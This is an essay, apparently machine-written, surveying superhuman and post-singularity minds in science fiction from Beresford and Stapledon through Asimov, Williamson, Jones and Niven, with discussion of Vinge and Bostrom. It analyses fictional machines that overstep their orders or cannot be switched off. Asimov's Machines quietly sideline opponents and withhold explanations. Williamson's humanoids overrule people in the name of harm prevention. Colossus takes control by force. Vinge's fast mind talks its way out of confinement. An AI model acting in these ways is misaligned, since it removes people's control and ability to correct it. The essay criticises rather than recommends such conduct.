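# Superhuman minds and post-singularity societies in science fiction, from Niven's protectors to Banks's Culture and MacLeod's novels

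## What a superhuman mind is, and why it is hard to write one

Science fiction writers have been inventing minds greater than human ones for more than a century. Some of these minds belong to mutants, people with surgically altered brains, or aliens, and a growing share belong to machines. Writers have also built whole societies around such minds to work out what the minds would want and how ordinary people would live beside them.

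Four novelists took those questions unusually far. The American writer Larry Niven imagined protectors, the brilliant adults of an alien species, whose instinct drives them to defend their descendants. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, wrote stories about superhuman intelligence and then argued in a 1993 essay that it was only decades away. In Scotland, Iain M. Banks put friendly machines in charge of a rich interstellar civilisation called the Culture, and Ken MacLeod wrote about the politics of sharing a solar system with minds that had surpassed humanity. Philosophers and computer researchers have argued over the same questions, and a few of their terms make the fiction much easier to discuss.

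### The terms

A superhuman intelligence is a mind, biological or artificial, that outperforms the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. A chess computer that beats every grandmaster is too narrow to qualify, as is a great mathematician who is bad at everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a slightly stricter definition, which Fitch quotes in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom. It requires the intellect to greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

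In *The Singularity* (1993), Vinge named two very different kinds of mind that could count as superhuman. The first, weak superhumanity, is a human-like mind that runs faster. Vinge asked readers to picture themselves as prisoners whose jailers think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, any prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. We could understand any of the prisoner's thoughts, which differ from ours only in how fast they come.

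Strong superhumanity is a mind of a different and greater kind. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what such a mind would be like, so he used an analogy. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would "add up to any human insight". If not, speed alone does not produce a greater kind of mind, and a human mind on fast hardware might be limited in the same way. Vinge allowed that a dog's mind might do better if it were cleverly rewired first. Bostrom later drew a similar distinction between speed and quality, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to a chapter of his book. He added collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects working together.

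The novelist Greg Egan doubts that there is any such upward direction. In Metamagician3000's *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he said that humans have already crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any being that has mastered abstract reasoning. His model is Turing completeness in computing. Once a machine can perform a few basic operations, a programmer can make it do any calculation that any other computer can do. Egan's 1988 home computer could in principle do the work of his 2008 one, if he kept swapping floppy disks. On this view, the dog is below the threshold, and any mind above it differs from ours only in things like speed and memory.

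The analogy probably supports Egan's view less than he thinks. Turing completeness describes what a machine can do with unlimited time and storage, and people have neither. Nobody who lives eighty years can follow an argument that takes ten thousand. It would also be an odd coincidence if the last threshold in the range of possible minds were one that our ancestors happened to cross. The question still matters a great deal to novelists, because if Egan is right they could write out a superhuman's thoughts, given enough pages, while if Vinge is right some of those thoughts could not be written down.

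The singularity, in Vinge's sense, is the point at which superhuman intelligence drives change and older models of the future stop working. He borrowed the word from mathematics and physics. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains that it marks a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and gives no useful result, as happens in theories of the centre of a black hole. In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, he said he first used the word this way at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982. He liked to illustrate the idea by saying that Mark Twain, brought to the present in a time machine, would understand our world after a day or two of explanation, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. We could understand a future shaped by ordinary inventions as Twain would understand our present, but one shaped by superhuman minds would be as unintelligible to us as our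 world is to the goldfish. A friend in robotics objected that nothing would be unintelligible to a person whose own intelligence rose along with the rest, and told Vinge that he intended to be such a person.

A post-singularity society is one that exists after superhuman minds have appeared, with or without humans in it. The Culture, for example, includes humans. The novelists disagreed about whether such a society would be pleasant, and the definition covers both possibilities.

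The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom states it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. It contradicts many people's expectation that great intelligence brings good sense or kindness. For example, an artificial mind could be far cleverer than any human and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

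The thesis depends on a narrow meaning of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Bostrom illustrates how narrow this is with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and so prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit called this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but notes that the man could still be a superb planner. He gives the same reply to anyone who thinks that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and feel bound by them. Perhaps a fully *rational* mind would, but a mind could lack whatever faculty that takes and still be very good at getting what it wants. This wins the argument partly by definition, but the definition is the right one for predicting what the mind will do.

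Fixed values are goals that a mind cannot revise, however intelligent it becomes. This idea is separate from orthogonality, since a mind devoted to counting sand might still be able to give up that goal. Bostrom thinks it usually would not, because an agent is more likely to reach its goal if it still has that goal in the future. He lists exceptions, such as an agent that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trust it. A mind's values may therefore stay the same because it cannot change them or because, judging by those values, it sees no reason to. The two cases can look identical from outside, so with each story it is worth asking which one the writer had in mind.

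### Campbell's letter

Such a mind can be defined in a sentence, but it is much harder to write one as a character. If you could predict every move a stronger chess player would make, you could make those moves yourself and play just as well. Similarly, an author who could write out a superhuman's reasoning step by step could reason like a superhuman. The article *Vinge law* gives this rule in the wording of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

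The rule is named after Vinge because of a story he did not get to publish. In 1962, as a high school senior, he set out to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. This was a story about intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence with drugs, surgery, genes or computer links rather than building a separate machine mind. In his introduction to the resulting story, included in Barnes & Noble's excerpt from *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls describing the plot at length to his younger sister, who said it sounded pretty dull except for the part about the chimpanzee. The chimpanzee was only a test animal that came before the human hero. Vinge decided she had a point, wrote the chimpanzee's story, and left the human for a sequel, which he considered the important story.

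John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, published "Bookworm, Run!" in 1966. Its hero, Norman, has access to everything in the United States government's central files and can barely manage the information. When he needs a password to open a door, he gets a secret report on the mathematics of passwords instead, and screams. A teenager could write this character because Norman has a superhuman memory but an ordinary, frightened, rather childlike mind.

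Vinge says in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers* that he never wrote the sequel about the first amplified human, but "once I tried something similar". Campbell rejected that attempt in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge law* reproduces Vinge's passage.

Later retellings are more definite than Vinge's own account. In *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*, Chiang says Vinge submitted a story about a superintelligent person in the 1960s, and others say the rejected work was the sequel itself. Vinge describes it only as something similar, gives no date, and quotes only the opening of the letter, so we can't tell how much of the reasoning was Campbell's and how much Vinge added later. Vinge certainly gave that reasoning a lot of weight. He wrote that he had tried a plain extrapolation of technology and found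 himself "precipitated over an abyss". He goes straight on to the singularity in the same passage, which is a natural step, because a writer who cannot portray the first amplified human cannot portray the world that a million of them would make.

The blogger James Wallace Harris thinks Campbell was wrong. In *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025), he points out that Campbell had been publishing stories of space travel decades before NASA existed, and had already printed A. E. van Vogt's *Slan* and plenty of other fiction about superhuman people. Harris advises imagining slight improvements on traits that some humans already have, such as an exceptional memory, and working out what difference they would make.

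Harris is right about the record, but the characters he finds believable are people somewhat better than their neighbours, and writing them is a different and easier task. SF Encyclopedia's *Intelligence* observes that surprisingly little of the genre gives a good idea of what a superior intelligence would feel like or even look like, and that readers must often take the intelligence on trust. Campbell's remark is false if he meant that nobody can write a story with a superhuman in it, but it has held up well as a claim about writing such a mind from the inside.

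### Ways round the problem

Authors have kept trying anyway, and most of them rely on one or more of five devices.

The oldest technique is to use a less intelligent narrator. In Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935), as Chiang notes, an unnamed journalist tells the life of a superhuman boy, so the reader learns only what a journalist could see and understand. The narrator's bafflement suggests that John is very intelligent, whereas the same gaps in a story told by John would suggest that Stapledon wasn't intelligent enough to fill them.

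An author can also show the results and leave out the reasoning. The hero of van Vogt's *The World of Null-A* (1945) reaches answers through great leaps of "non-Aristotelian" logic. SF Encyclopedia calls these leaps frequently incomprehensible and rather silly, which is always a risk when the reasoning is left out. More careful writers work backwards. They pick a puzzle whose answer they already know, plant the tool for solving it some chapters earlier, or make a plan succeed when it only sounds brilliant. Yudkowsky, who catalogued these tricks, thinks they can make a character somewhat cleverer than the author, though always with some trade-off.

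A character can also think faster than the author, and Niven has observed that a puzzle which takes the author months can take the character seconds. George O. Smith's *The Fourth "R"* (1959) speeds up a whole childhood in a similar way. A machine trains the brain of a five-year-old, who ends up with a mature intellect and a small boy's feelings. Authors can use their own minds as the model for a character like that, but not for strong superhumanity, and Niven still found superhumanly intelligent characters very hard to write.

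The lesson Vinge preferred to draw from the Campbell letter was to keep the supermen offstage. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters skip the singularity in suspended time and come out after everyone else has gone. Killing the superhuman early has much the same effect. Chiang points out that J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), generally considered the first novel about superintelligence, has its prodigy die before he can do much. Vinge also suggested showing the superman as a child, in disguise or, as one television comedy had done, senile.

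The remaining device is to give the mind a goal so narrow that readers can predict what it will try to achieve, even if they can't predict how. Niven's protectors, which live to defend their bloodlines, are the standard example.

### Why a narrow goal helps

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, explains the mechanism without referring to novels. Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can confidently predict that you will reach the airport, because you know what your friend wants and trust your friend to be competent. Greater skill makes the result easier to predict even as it makes the individual moves harder to guess. An amateur can't guess Garry Kasparov's chess moves, for example, but can safely bet that he will win.

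This almost gives novelists a way around the rule about characters and authors. They still can't reproduce the mind's reasoning, but the story can do without most of it if the author knows the goal and writes the outcome. Bostrom similarly argues that we could partly predict a real superintelligence, even one whose thinking is opaque to us, if we knew what goal its designers managed to give it or that it began as a copy of a human mind. Even if we knew almost nothing about its final goals, we could still predict something about it, since nearly any goal gives a mind reasons to survive and to keep that goal.

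The loophole depends on assumptions about the mind's values. If intelligence determined what a mind wanted, an author would need superhuman insight to find out the goal, and would again face the problem Campbell left Vinge with. So something like the orthogonality thesis has to be true, at least inside the story. The mind's values must also be fixed, so that its goal stays the same as it grows. Finally, a human must be able to recognise when the goal has been achieved. That is easy with checkmate or a living descendant, but not with "the good of everyone". A mind that pursued everyone's good with superhuman judgement might do things that neither author nor reader could foresee or even approve of. This alone makes benevolent superhumans harder to write than obsessive ones.

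That should make readers careful about what they infer from the fiction. SF Encyclopedia notes that superintelligence in these stories often comes with cold indifference and casual amorality, and suggests this may be because we don't like the thought of being outclassed. Convenience may also explain some of it. A single-minded genius is the kind of superhuman a human author can plot, so such characters would be common in fiction whether or not real superhuman minds were likely to be single-minded.

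## Gifted mutants, enhanced brains and obedient machines, 1911 to 1966

Two kinds of story about superhuman minds were well established before Niven wrote his. In one, an unusual birth, an operation or a change in nature raises human intelligence, and the resulting person no longer wants what other people want. In the other, engineers build a machine and give it orders it cannot disobey. Few of these writers set out a theory of where values come from, but each plot depends on one.

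### A child without habits

The English novelist J. D. Beresford used a theory of habit to explain the prodigy in *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911). Ginger Stott, a famous cricketer whose career is over, wants to father the world's greatest bowler and decides that the boy must be born with no habits to unlearn. He and his wife wish hard for such a child during the pregnancy, and their son, Victor, is born without habits. The narrator thinks that inherited instinct and childhood imitation hold ordinary minds back, and that Victor is free of both.

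This is hopeless as biology, but it resembles an idea of the respected French philosopher Henri Bergson. His "creative evolution" suggested that a higher human type might emerge because people fervently desired one, though the Stotts wanted only a bowler. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Superman* counts Beresford among the writers Bergson inspired.

When Victor is four, a local landowner named Challis lets him use his library, and Victor spends three weeks there reading all of an encyclopaedia. When he picks up the index, the two men watching him take it as proof that he hasn't understood a word, because people don't read indexes. He checks a few headings, shuts it, dismisses the encyclopaedia as elementary patchwork and talks for six hours. Challis follows only a fraction of the argument, but that is enough to make him dispute it fiercely and, later, leave for China. Beresford never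 gives the argument itself, only a second-hand account of its effect on a clever man.

Victor wants very little. He asks whether there are others of his kind, and whether these books are all there is. The narrator says that ambition meant nothing to Victor, and that he had no more use for human admiration than a man would have for the admiration of sheep. This fits the theory of habit rather well, since a child who inherits and copies nothing may also lack most desires, though Beresford doesn't dwell on the connection.

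SF Encyclopedia describes the novel as focused on the child's feelings, but these are mostly hidden, and the feelings we see are those of the people he frightens. Challis comes nearest to an explanation when he argues that a mind with nothing left to find out would have no reason to act, because our pleasure lies in solving problems. But Challis is a comfortable amateur scholar defending his own pleasures, so I would not rely on him much to understand Victor.

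Victor drowns in a shallow pond as a small boy. The jury calls it an accident, but the narrator is certain that somebody pushed him in and held him down. He hints that it was the local rector, whose authority the boy had ignored.

### John's wolves and tigers

Olaf Stapledon, an English philosopher and novelist, wrote *Odd John* (1935) with Beresford's book in mind. Its narrator mentions Victor Stott by name, calls his development pathetically one-sided, and promises a mind both more superhuman and "more broadly human". John Wainwright is born after an eleven-month pregnancy and doesn't walk until he is six. Before he is five, he tells his mother that counting in tens is stupid, because twelve divides evenly by three and four and ten does not. This makes John convincing because readers can check his reasoning. He later calls the great philosophers' work a mixture of fine thinking and childish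 mistakes, but he gives hardly any examples, so readers can't check that judgment.

Unlike Victor, John has a purpose. He discovers it at the age of nine, when a policeman shines a torch on him as he hangs by his fingertips from the wall of a house he has just burgled. Within a few seconds he realises that he belongs to a different species and that his task is to "advance the spirit" on this planet, either by taking charge of ordinary humans or by founding a finer type. He considers surrender and suicide but decides that either would betray the task. He then drops on the policeman, a friend of his named Smithson, and stabs him through the heart. He hates doing it but feels no remorse afterwards.

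The later killings are worse. While John is sailing the world to find others like himself, he and two companions rescue the survivors of a sinking steamer, realise that an inquiry would expose them, and shoot all the survivors. They then choose a Pacific island for their colony and find people living on it. John tells the islanders that the newcomers are gods who need the island, and orders them to build a great pyre, lie down on it and die. Under his hypnotic influence they all do so gladly, including the children.

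When the narrator, whom John calls Fido, protests about the shipwreck, John answers seriously that human beings should die rather than kill others of their own mental order. But they kill wolves and tigers so that brighter spirits can flourish, and he says the sailors were to him as those animals are to humans. He asks whether Fido, in a world of great apes who were clever and even lovable but violent, would have given up founding a human world rather than kill. John adds that he would wipe out humanity if he could, because humans will destroy the colony if they find it.

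This argument assumes that the value of a life depends on the level of its mind and that the ban on killing protects only John's own kind. Neither follows from John's being cleverer than the sailors. A being as far above John as he is above Fido could use the same reasoning to kill John. The comparison with wolves also leaves out that the sailors, unlike wolves, could be asked to keep a secret. They were grateful, talked freely with their rescuers and had promised to speak up for them. John's party tried to erase their memories and, when that failed, resorted to guns.

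The superior minds in the book also disagree with one another. A child in the Hebrides has powers like John's and uses them to try to destroy him. A blind Tibetan monk helps the colony but won't join it, because he thinks his own spiritual work matters more. Lo, the colonist closest to John, keeps rereading Jane Austen and tells him that *Homo sapiens* still has a lot to teach him about personality. We would expect less disagreement if higher intelligence led to a single higher morality.

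Fido, our only witness to John's moral superiority, calls himself John's slave and knows that John uses him. Fido concludes that John must be right and that he himself must be too stupid to see why, but this reasoning would excuse anything.

Some evidence supports John. His fear of humanity turns out to be justified, and the colonists later refuse a chance to save themselves by force. One of them designs a ray that could destroy a battleship forty miles away, but after a silent meeting lasting hours, they all agree not to build it, knowing that they will die as a result. Ordinary selfish killers would hardly do that. But the colonist who persuades them considers only what the war would do to the colonists, not to the people they would kill. This colonist argues that years of slaughter would ruin them for their real work of worship, and suggests that they might come through such a war well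 enough if they were thirty years older.

It is hard to say how much of this Stapledon endorsed. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction observes that he and most other early writers on the theme sided with their superhumans and shared their scorn for contemporary humanity. But HiLobrow's *SEMIOPUNK (8)* records that he was a conscientious objector in the First World War and served with a Quaker-funded ambulance unit, which makes it unlikely that he simply approved of John's killings. Fido remarks that ordinary colonists would have brought the islanders prayer books, rum and disease, and mourned for them once they were all dead. Stapledon probably aimed this remark at readers who would condemn John but had never thought to condemn an empire for acting on much the same argument.

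The colony ends in December 1933, when an explosion destroys the settlement and the island sinks. Fido suspects that the colonists did it themselves, after holding off a gang of hired killers just long enough to finish their spiritual task, but he can't say what they achieved.

John also leaves behind a document claiming to tell the whole story of the cosmos. Ewing (2023), in *Odd John by Olaf Stapledon*, points out that this fairly accurately describes Stapledon's next novel, *Star Maker* (1937), which he had begun before he finished *Odd John*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stapledon, Olaf* describes *Star Maker*'s universe of "minded" worlds and the narrator's final meeting with the pitiless Star Maker. Stapledon puts these minds in an immensely remote future, so unlike John they don't have to live in an English suburb or hide from the police. Other writers could do the same and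 leave the intervening years blank. Vinge later wrote that they had lost this option, because the unknowable now seemed to be coming soon.

### Starting from the bottom

American writers of the 1950s found another way to make great intelligence believable. They started with an animal or a slow-witted person, which SF Encyclopedia explains kept the higher intelligence from being hopelessly out of reach of our own. The reader can follow the mind through familiar levels of intelligence before it surpasses them.

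In Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), the Earth moves out of a region of space that has damped intelligence throughout history, and every person and animal becomes far cleverer within days. Anderson first shows the practical results, as people walk away from jobs that now bore them, cities start to run short of food, and farm animals learn to open gates. Later, when his scientists need only a word or a gesture to make themselves understood, he prints the fragment and fills in the rest in brackets. The method is clumsy, but it conveys how much they leave unsaid.

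Greater intelligence doesn't simply make the novel's characters wise. The physicist Peter Corinth is exhilarated, but his wife Sheila can't bear what she now understands and deliberately damages her mind to recover something like her old self. A group of conspirators tries to restore the damping field for everybody. The most intelligent humans eventually leave for the stars and hand the Earth to people such as Archie Brock, a farmhand who was mentally disabled before the change and now has a good ordinary mind. They are about as far above Brock as John is above Fido.

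Daniel Keyes worked on a much smaller scale in "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), which he expanded into a novel in 1966. Charlie Gordon has an IQ of 68, and surgeons try to triple it with an operation that has already worked on a mouse called Algernon. Charlie tells the story in progress reports whose spelling, grammar and range of ideas improve week by week, so readers can judge his intelligence from the writing itself. Keyes spends little time on the period when Charlie is most intelligent, where he would have had to invent works of genius. He shows Charlie growing impatient with professors who know only their own subjects, and leaves most of the rest of Charlie's genius to the reader's imagination.

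At first Charlie wants to be clever so that people will like him. The operation lets him see that his friends at work have been laughing at him for years. He becomes hungry for knowledge, and then arrogant. The turning point comes in a restaurant, where a slow-witted boy drops some dishes and the customers laugh. Charlie laughs too, then recognises himself in the boy. After that he wants to use his intelligence to help people like them both.

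Charlie's kindness comes from his memory of having been slow, and at his cleverest he is often less kind than he was at the start. In the novel he warns that intelligence without affection leads to breakdown. His research then shows that artificially raised intelligence fades, and that larger gains fade faster. His reports return to their old misspellings, and in the last one he asks someone to put flowers on the mouse's grave.

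### Speedy and the selenium pool

The manufacturer builds values into Isaac Asimov's robots, so they don't work out their own. The three laws they follow first appear in full in *Runaround* (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the others.

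The story is about a robot caught in a conflict between two of these laws. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Donovan casually tells their robot, Speedy, to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy is still out there, running in circles round the pool and quoting Gilbert and Sullivan.

Powell works out why. Each Law produces a "potential" in the robot's brain, and the robot follows the stronger one. The potential from the order is the same wherever Speedy stands, but the potential from danger grows as he nears the pool, where volcanic gas containing carbon monoxide can corrode his iron body. Normally the order would outweigh the danger all the way to the pool. But Speedy is an expensive model, so the makers strengthened his Third Law, and Donovan put no urgency into the order. The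 two potentials are therefore equal at a certain distance from the pool. Speedy retreats when he gets closer than that and advances when he is further away, so he runs round the pool in a rough circle.

The engineers first try to raise *D*. They have two older robots throw jars of oxalic acid behind Speedy. The acid breaks down in the heat and gives off more carbon monoxide. Speedy runs towards the engineers, stops, and drifts back as the gas disperses. Powell realises that seven tons of acid wouldn't have helped, because changing *D* only moves the point of balance.

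So Powell turns to the First Law. He walks out into sunlight that his suit can withstand for about twenty minutes, goes too far to get back alone, and calls for help. The threat to a human life overrides both other potentials, and Speedy carries him to safety. The old robot that Powell had been riding also comes after him, although its makers designed it not to move without a rider and Powell orders it to stop.

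As worded, the Laws should have prevented all this. The Second Law outranks the Third, so Speedy should obey even a casual order, whatever the danger to himself. He gets stuck because his makers designed his brain to weigh the Laws against each other instead of ranking them, and gave the Third extra weight to protect their investment. Asimov doesn't dwell on the fact that the rules in the brain differ slightly from those in the handbook, which nobody notices until the engineers' lives depend on it. Vinge later objected to such rules on other grounds, arguing that a machine free of them would outperform one bound by them.

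### When the protectors take over

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the Laws work perfectly and the result is more disturbing. Four computers, the Machines, run the world's economy and have ended war and unemployment. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, notices small faults. LitCharts' *I, Robot* lists a canal in Mexico that is two months late, a shortfall at the Almaden mercury mines and layoffs at a hydroponics plant. Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary* explains that no human can check the Machines directly, because earlier machines helped design them. When Byerley asks them about the faults, they reply, "The matter admits of no explanation."

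Byerley suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a movement opposed to the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin has a different explanation, which COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* traces to the First Law. The Machines apply the Law to humanity as a whole. Humanity now depends on them, so anything that threatens them threatens humanity. They have therefore been quietly easing the Society's members out of positions of influence. Each fault loses someone a job or a promotion but does no worse harm. The Machines won't explain themselves, because the explanation would hurt people too.

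Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. She argues that economic forces and wars always pushed people about, and that the Machines at least mean well. But she can't tell whether they are succeeding. She admits that nobody knows whether the ultimate good of humanity requires more industry, a return to farming or something else, and that only the Machines are in a position to find out. Asimov later made the Machines' reading of the First Law explicit as a "Zeroth Law", placed above the other three, which forbids a robot to harm humanity or let it come to harm.

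Jack Williamson had already imagined much less tactful guardians in "With Folded Hands" (1947). His robots, called humanoids, have a single Prime Directive, which is to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. They arrive in the town of a robot salesman named Underhill and offer their services free. Soon they won't let him drive because driving is dangerous, or let his wife cook because kitchens contain knives. They fit the house with doors that only they can open. The humanoids are working as designed and without malice. Almost everything people do carries some risk, and a directive to prevent all harm covers small risks as well as large ones.

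Worst of all, the humanoids treat unhappiness as a kind of harm. People who resent their care receive drugs or brain surgery until they are content. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids after a war that his earlier discoveries had made possible. He trusted machines more than people, so he made the directive impossible for anyone to alter, including himself. He tries to destroy the central brain that controls the humanoids, but fails. They operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, convinced that he never invented anything. Underhill hastily assures them that he is happy too.

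Sledge's precaution makes the disaster permanent. If the directive could be changed, he could have corrected it once he saw what it did, but a general who wanted an army could have changed it too. Williamson offers no way out of this dilemma. The directive also tells the humanoids to obey, but this gives people little control because the humanoids refuse any order that would expose someone to harm. Asimov's Laws also put protection above obedience, but his early robots have a narrow idea of harm, so they do not impose the humanoids' kind of care on his engineers. Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* later gave the Three Laws to a machine with almost unlimited power.

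In *Colossus* (1966), by the British novelist D. F. Jones, the United States gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy, traitor or nervous president can interfere. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. The machines then take charge of the world. They promise to end war and famine, and they kill people who resist. Colossus tells its designer, Charles Forbin, that he will come to love it.

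*Colossus* fits the pattern of the obedient machine less neatly than the other stories do. The computer's builders wanted it to defend one country, but it ends up ruling all of them in partnership with the enemy's computer. It may still be following its instructions, since joint rule is a very effective way to prevent an attack, or it may have outgrown them and want power. Jones allows both readings, and the difference has no practical importance for Forbin, who helped to design a machine that nobody could switch off.

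### Changed minds and unchanged orders

In the stories of raised intelligence, characters' values change along with their minds. John acquires a life's purpose in seconds, and Charlie's wishes change almost as fast as his spelling improves. But the writers disagree about the direction of the change, so a reader of these stories couldn't predict how a character would treat other people just from knowing that he had become superhuman. John's insight leads him to clear an island of its people, while Anderson's geniuses leave Earth to less intelligent people.

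Asimov's and Williamson's machines keep the values they started with, and do harm by acting on them. Those fixed values make Speedy easier to predict, once Powell has worked out the strengths of his Laws. The Machines and the humanoids are much harder to predict, even though their orders never change, because "harm" can cover so much. Speedy only needs to recognise a man dying in front of him, but a more capable machine can trace harm through an economy or find it in a discontented mind, so it takes the same order to require far more.

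A goal that even a genius could not reinterpret would have to be much more concrete than "guard men from harm". It would also be stranger in a former human being than in a machine. None of these writers imagined a person who gained intelligence but lost the freedom to choose how to use it.

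## Niven's protectors: great intelligence without freedom to choose

Larry Niven's story "The Adults" appeared in *Galaxy* magazine in 1967 and, with a few changes, became the first half of his novel *Protector* (1973). Jack Brennan, an asteroid miner and occasional smuggler, meets an alien ship on its way into the solar system. He eats a root that the alien has brought and wakes up far more intelligent than any human, but able to want only one thing.

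### Why old people have swollen joints

The Pak are aliens from a planet near the centre of the galaxy. A young Pak is a breeder, which the novel, as quoted in a review at Worlds Without End, calls "a biped just short of intelligence". At about forty-two in Earth years, the breeder starts to find the smell of the tree-of-life plant irresistible. It gorges on the root, and a virus in the root turns the breeder into an adult, or protector.

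The protector's joints swell, which gives its muscles more leverage. Its skin wrinkles into armour, its fingernails become retractable claws, its mouth hardens into a beak, and a second heart grows near the groin. It loses its sexual organs and all interest in sex. Its brain expands, and it goes from being less intelligent than a human to being much more intelligent. If nobody kills it, it can live for tens of thousands of years.

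Niven developed the idea of protectors from human old age. Elderly people have swollen joints, wrinkled skin and missing teeth, and women live for decades after menopause, which is puzzling if evolution rewards only breeding. In the novel, we are descended from Pak breeders whose protectors brought them to Earth millions of years ago. Tree-of-life grew here, but the soil lacked something that the virus needed. The protectors died out, the breeders evolved into us, and the ailments of old age are a failed transformation into protectors.

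The biology has aged badly. Jo Walton, reviewing the novel for Reactor, points out that we have since learned how much genetic code we share with the rest of life on Earth. Niven makes the other primates descendants of the Pak too, but that doesn't solve the problem, because primates share a great deal of their genetic code with mice. Walton also notes that the change resembles menopause more than anything else, yet every protector we see in the book is male.

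A protector has "no urge except the urge to protect his bloodline", in a line that Worlds Without End quotes. It recognises its descendants by smell and kills mutant children because they smell wrong, so the Pak have hardly evolved in millions of years. A protector whose last descendant dies loses its appetite and starves to death. A few survive by coming to regard the entire Pak species as their children.

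That escape matters to the rest of Niven's argument because the urge to protect is fixed but doesn't by itself determine whom a protector protects, so the people it protects can change.

### One best move

Niven argues that protectors have almost no free will because they are so intelligent. A person who can cross a river by bridge, ford or boat may hesitate because they don't know which is quickest, or because they wonder whether the trip is worth making. A protector sees at once that the ford is best and can't ask whether it ought to cross at all, so it has only one option and takes it.

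This makes protectors the clearest case of the friend driving to the airport. The blog post *Protector by Larry Niven* (mporcius, 2021) opens with a passage from the novel about the changed Brennan. According to the passage, anyone who knew his surroundings and motives "could predict his actions exactly", but it ends with the question of what goes on in his mind. Niven can therefore write about Brennan from outside with some confidence. He even begins the book from a protector's point of view, which works because we soon know what that protector wants.

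I think this argument overstates the role of intelligence, though. A father who sees a toddler falling into a pond and grabs her at once is no less free because he saw so quickly what to do. The protector is different because it can't question whether its goal is good. Charlie Gordon could question his goals, so greater intelligence gave him more to choose between. A stupid creature with a protector's instinct would hesitate and make mistakes, which might look like choice from outside, but it would be no freer.

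Intelligence does, however, let a protector pursue its desire all the way. Most people's strongest desires have limited consequences because people are forgetful, lazy or bad at planning.

### Phssthpok's reason to eat

The alien Brennan meets is called Phssthpok. War has killed most of his relatives, and he should have starved. Instead, he spends years in a library, where he learns about the ancient colony ship that ran into trouble on Earth. He decides that its breeders need him and sets off with a supply of roots. According to the publisher's description at Random House Books, he has been travelling for most of his thirty-two thousand years to help a group that left about two and a half million years before.

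At twenty-five years to a generation, about a hundred thousand generations separate the colonists from the people Phssthpok hopes to find, which makes his errand look absurd. A human rescuer would probably doubt that these descendants still needed rescuing. Phssthpok supposes they do, and he needs the mission himself because, according to the review at Fantasy Literature, he is likely to stop eating and die if he doesn't find them soon.

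He left behind a planet that is almost never at peace. Every protector wants its own descendants to flourish, and land that feeds one family can't feed another. Protectors do form alliances, but each will break an alliance as soon as that helps its bloodline. Its allies are clever enough to know this, so each protector does better by attacking first. The protectors are reasoning correctly from what they want, and TV Tropes observes that their behavior doesn't come from cynicism.

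Despite their intelligence, protectors don't negotiate, because a promise is only useful if the other side has reason to think you will keep it after it stops suiting you. Bostrom's agent that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal could offer such a reason. Protectors can't change their goals, so the fixed goal that makes each of them so effective also keeps them at war. They do have a common interest in the root. TV Tropes suggests that they have avoided extinction because they all know their bloodlines would be doomed without it.

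Two protectors with the same instinct can therefore be deadly enemies, because each protects its own children. Childless protectors who have adopted the whole species don't have this conflict and can work together for as long as the cause lasts. Brennan eventually builds his strategy on this difference.

### What Brennan does for us

Soon after his change, Brennan kills Phssthpok. The alien had crossed much of the galaxy to help humanity, but Brennan now has humans to protect, and he judges the help dangerous. He then hides in the outer solar system for about two centuries and secretly steers human affairs. To stay informed about ordinary people, he occasionally kidnaps one, keeps them for a few months, erases their memory of the stay and returns them with some money.

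He also exterminates the native Martians. Water is deadly to them, so he drops an ice asteroid on Mars. They were hostile but primitive, and posed very little danger to anyone who stayed off the planet. We should still expect a protector to kill them, because outsiders' lives count for nothing to him and even a tiny risk to those he protects is worth removing. Williamson's humanoids used much the same reasoning when they took away the kitchen knives.

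Unlike Phssthpok, Brennan had a whole adult life to remember after the change. Walton stresses that a Pak breeder has no real thoughts before it. TV Tropes records Brennan's claim to be an exception to the rule about free will. mporcius describes the Pak as almost like robots, with no interest in art or abstract thought, whereas Niven's humans read novels and admire scenery. mporcius thinks human protectors can hope to win because they have led fuller lives.

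But I doubt the exception matters much. Brennan's human past gives him more ways to protect people, and perhaps a livelier imagination, but it doesn't lead him to leave them alone or ask them what they want.

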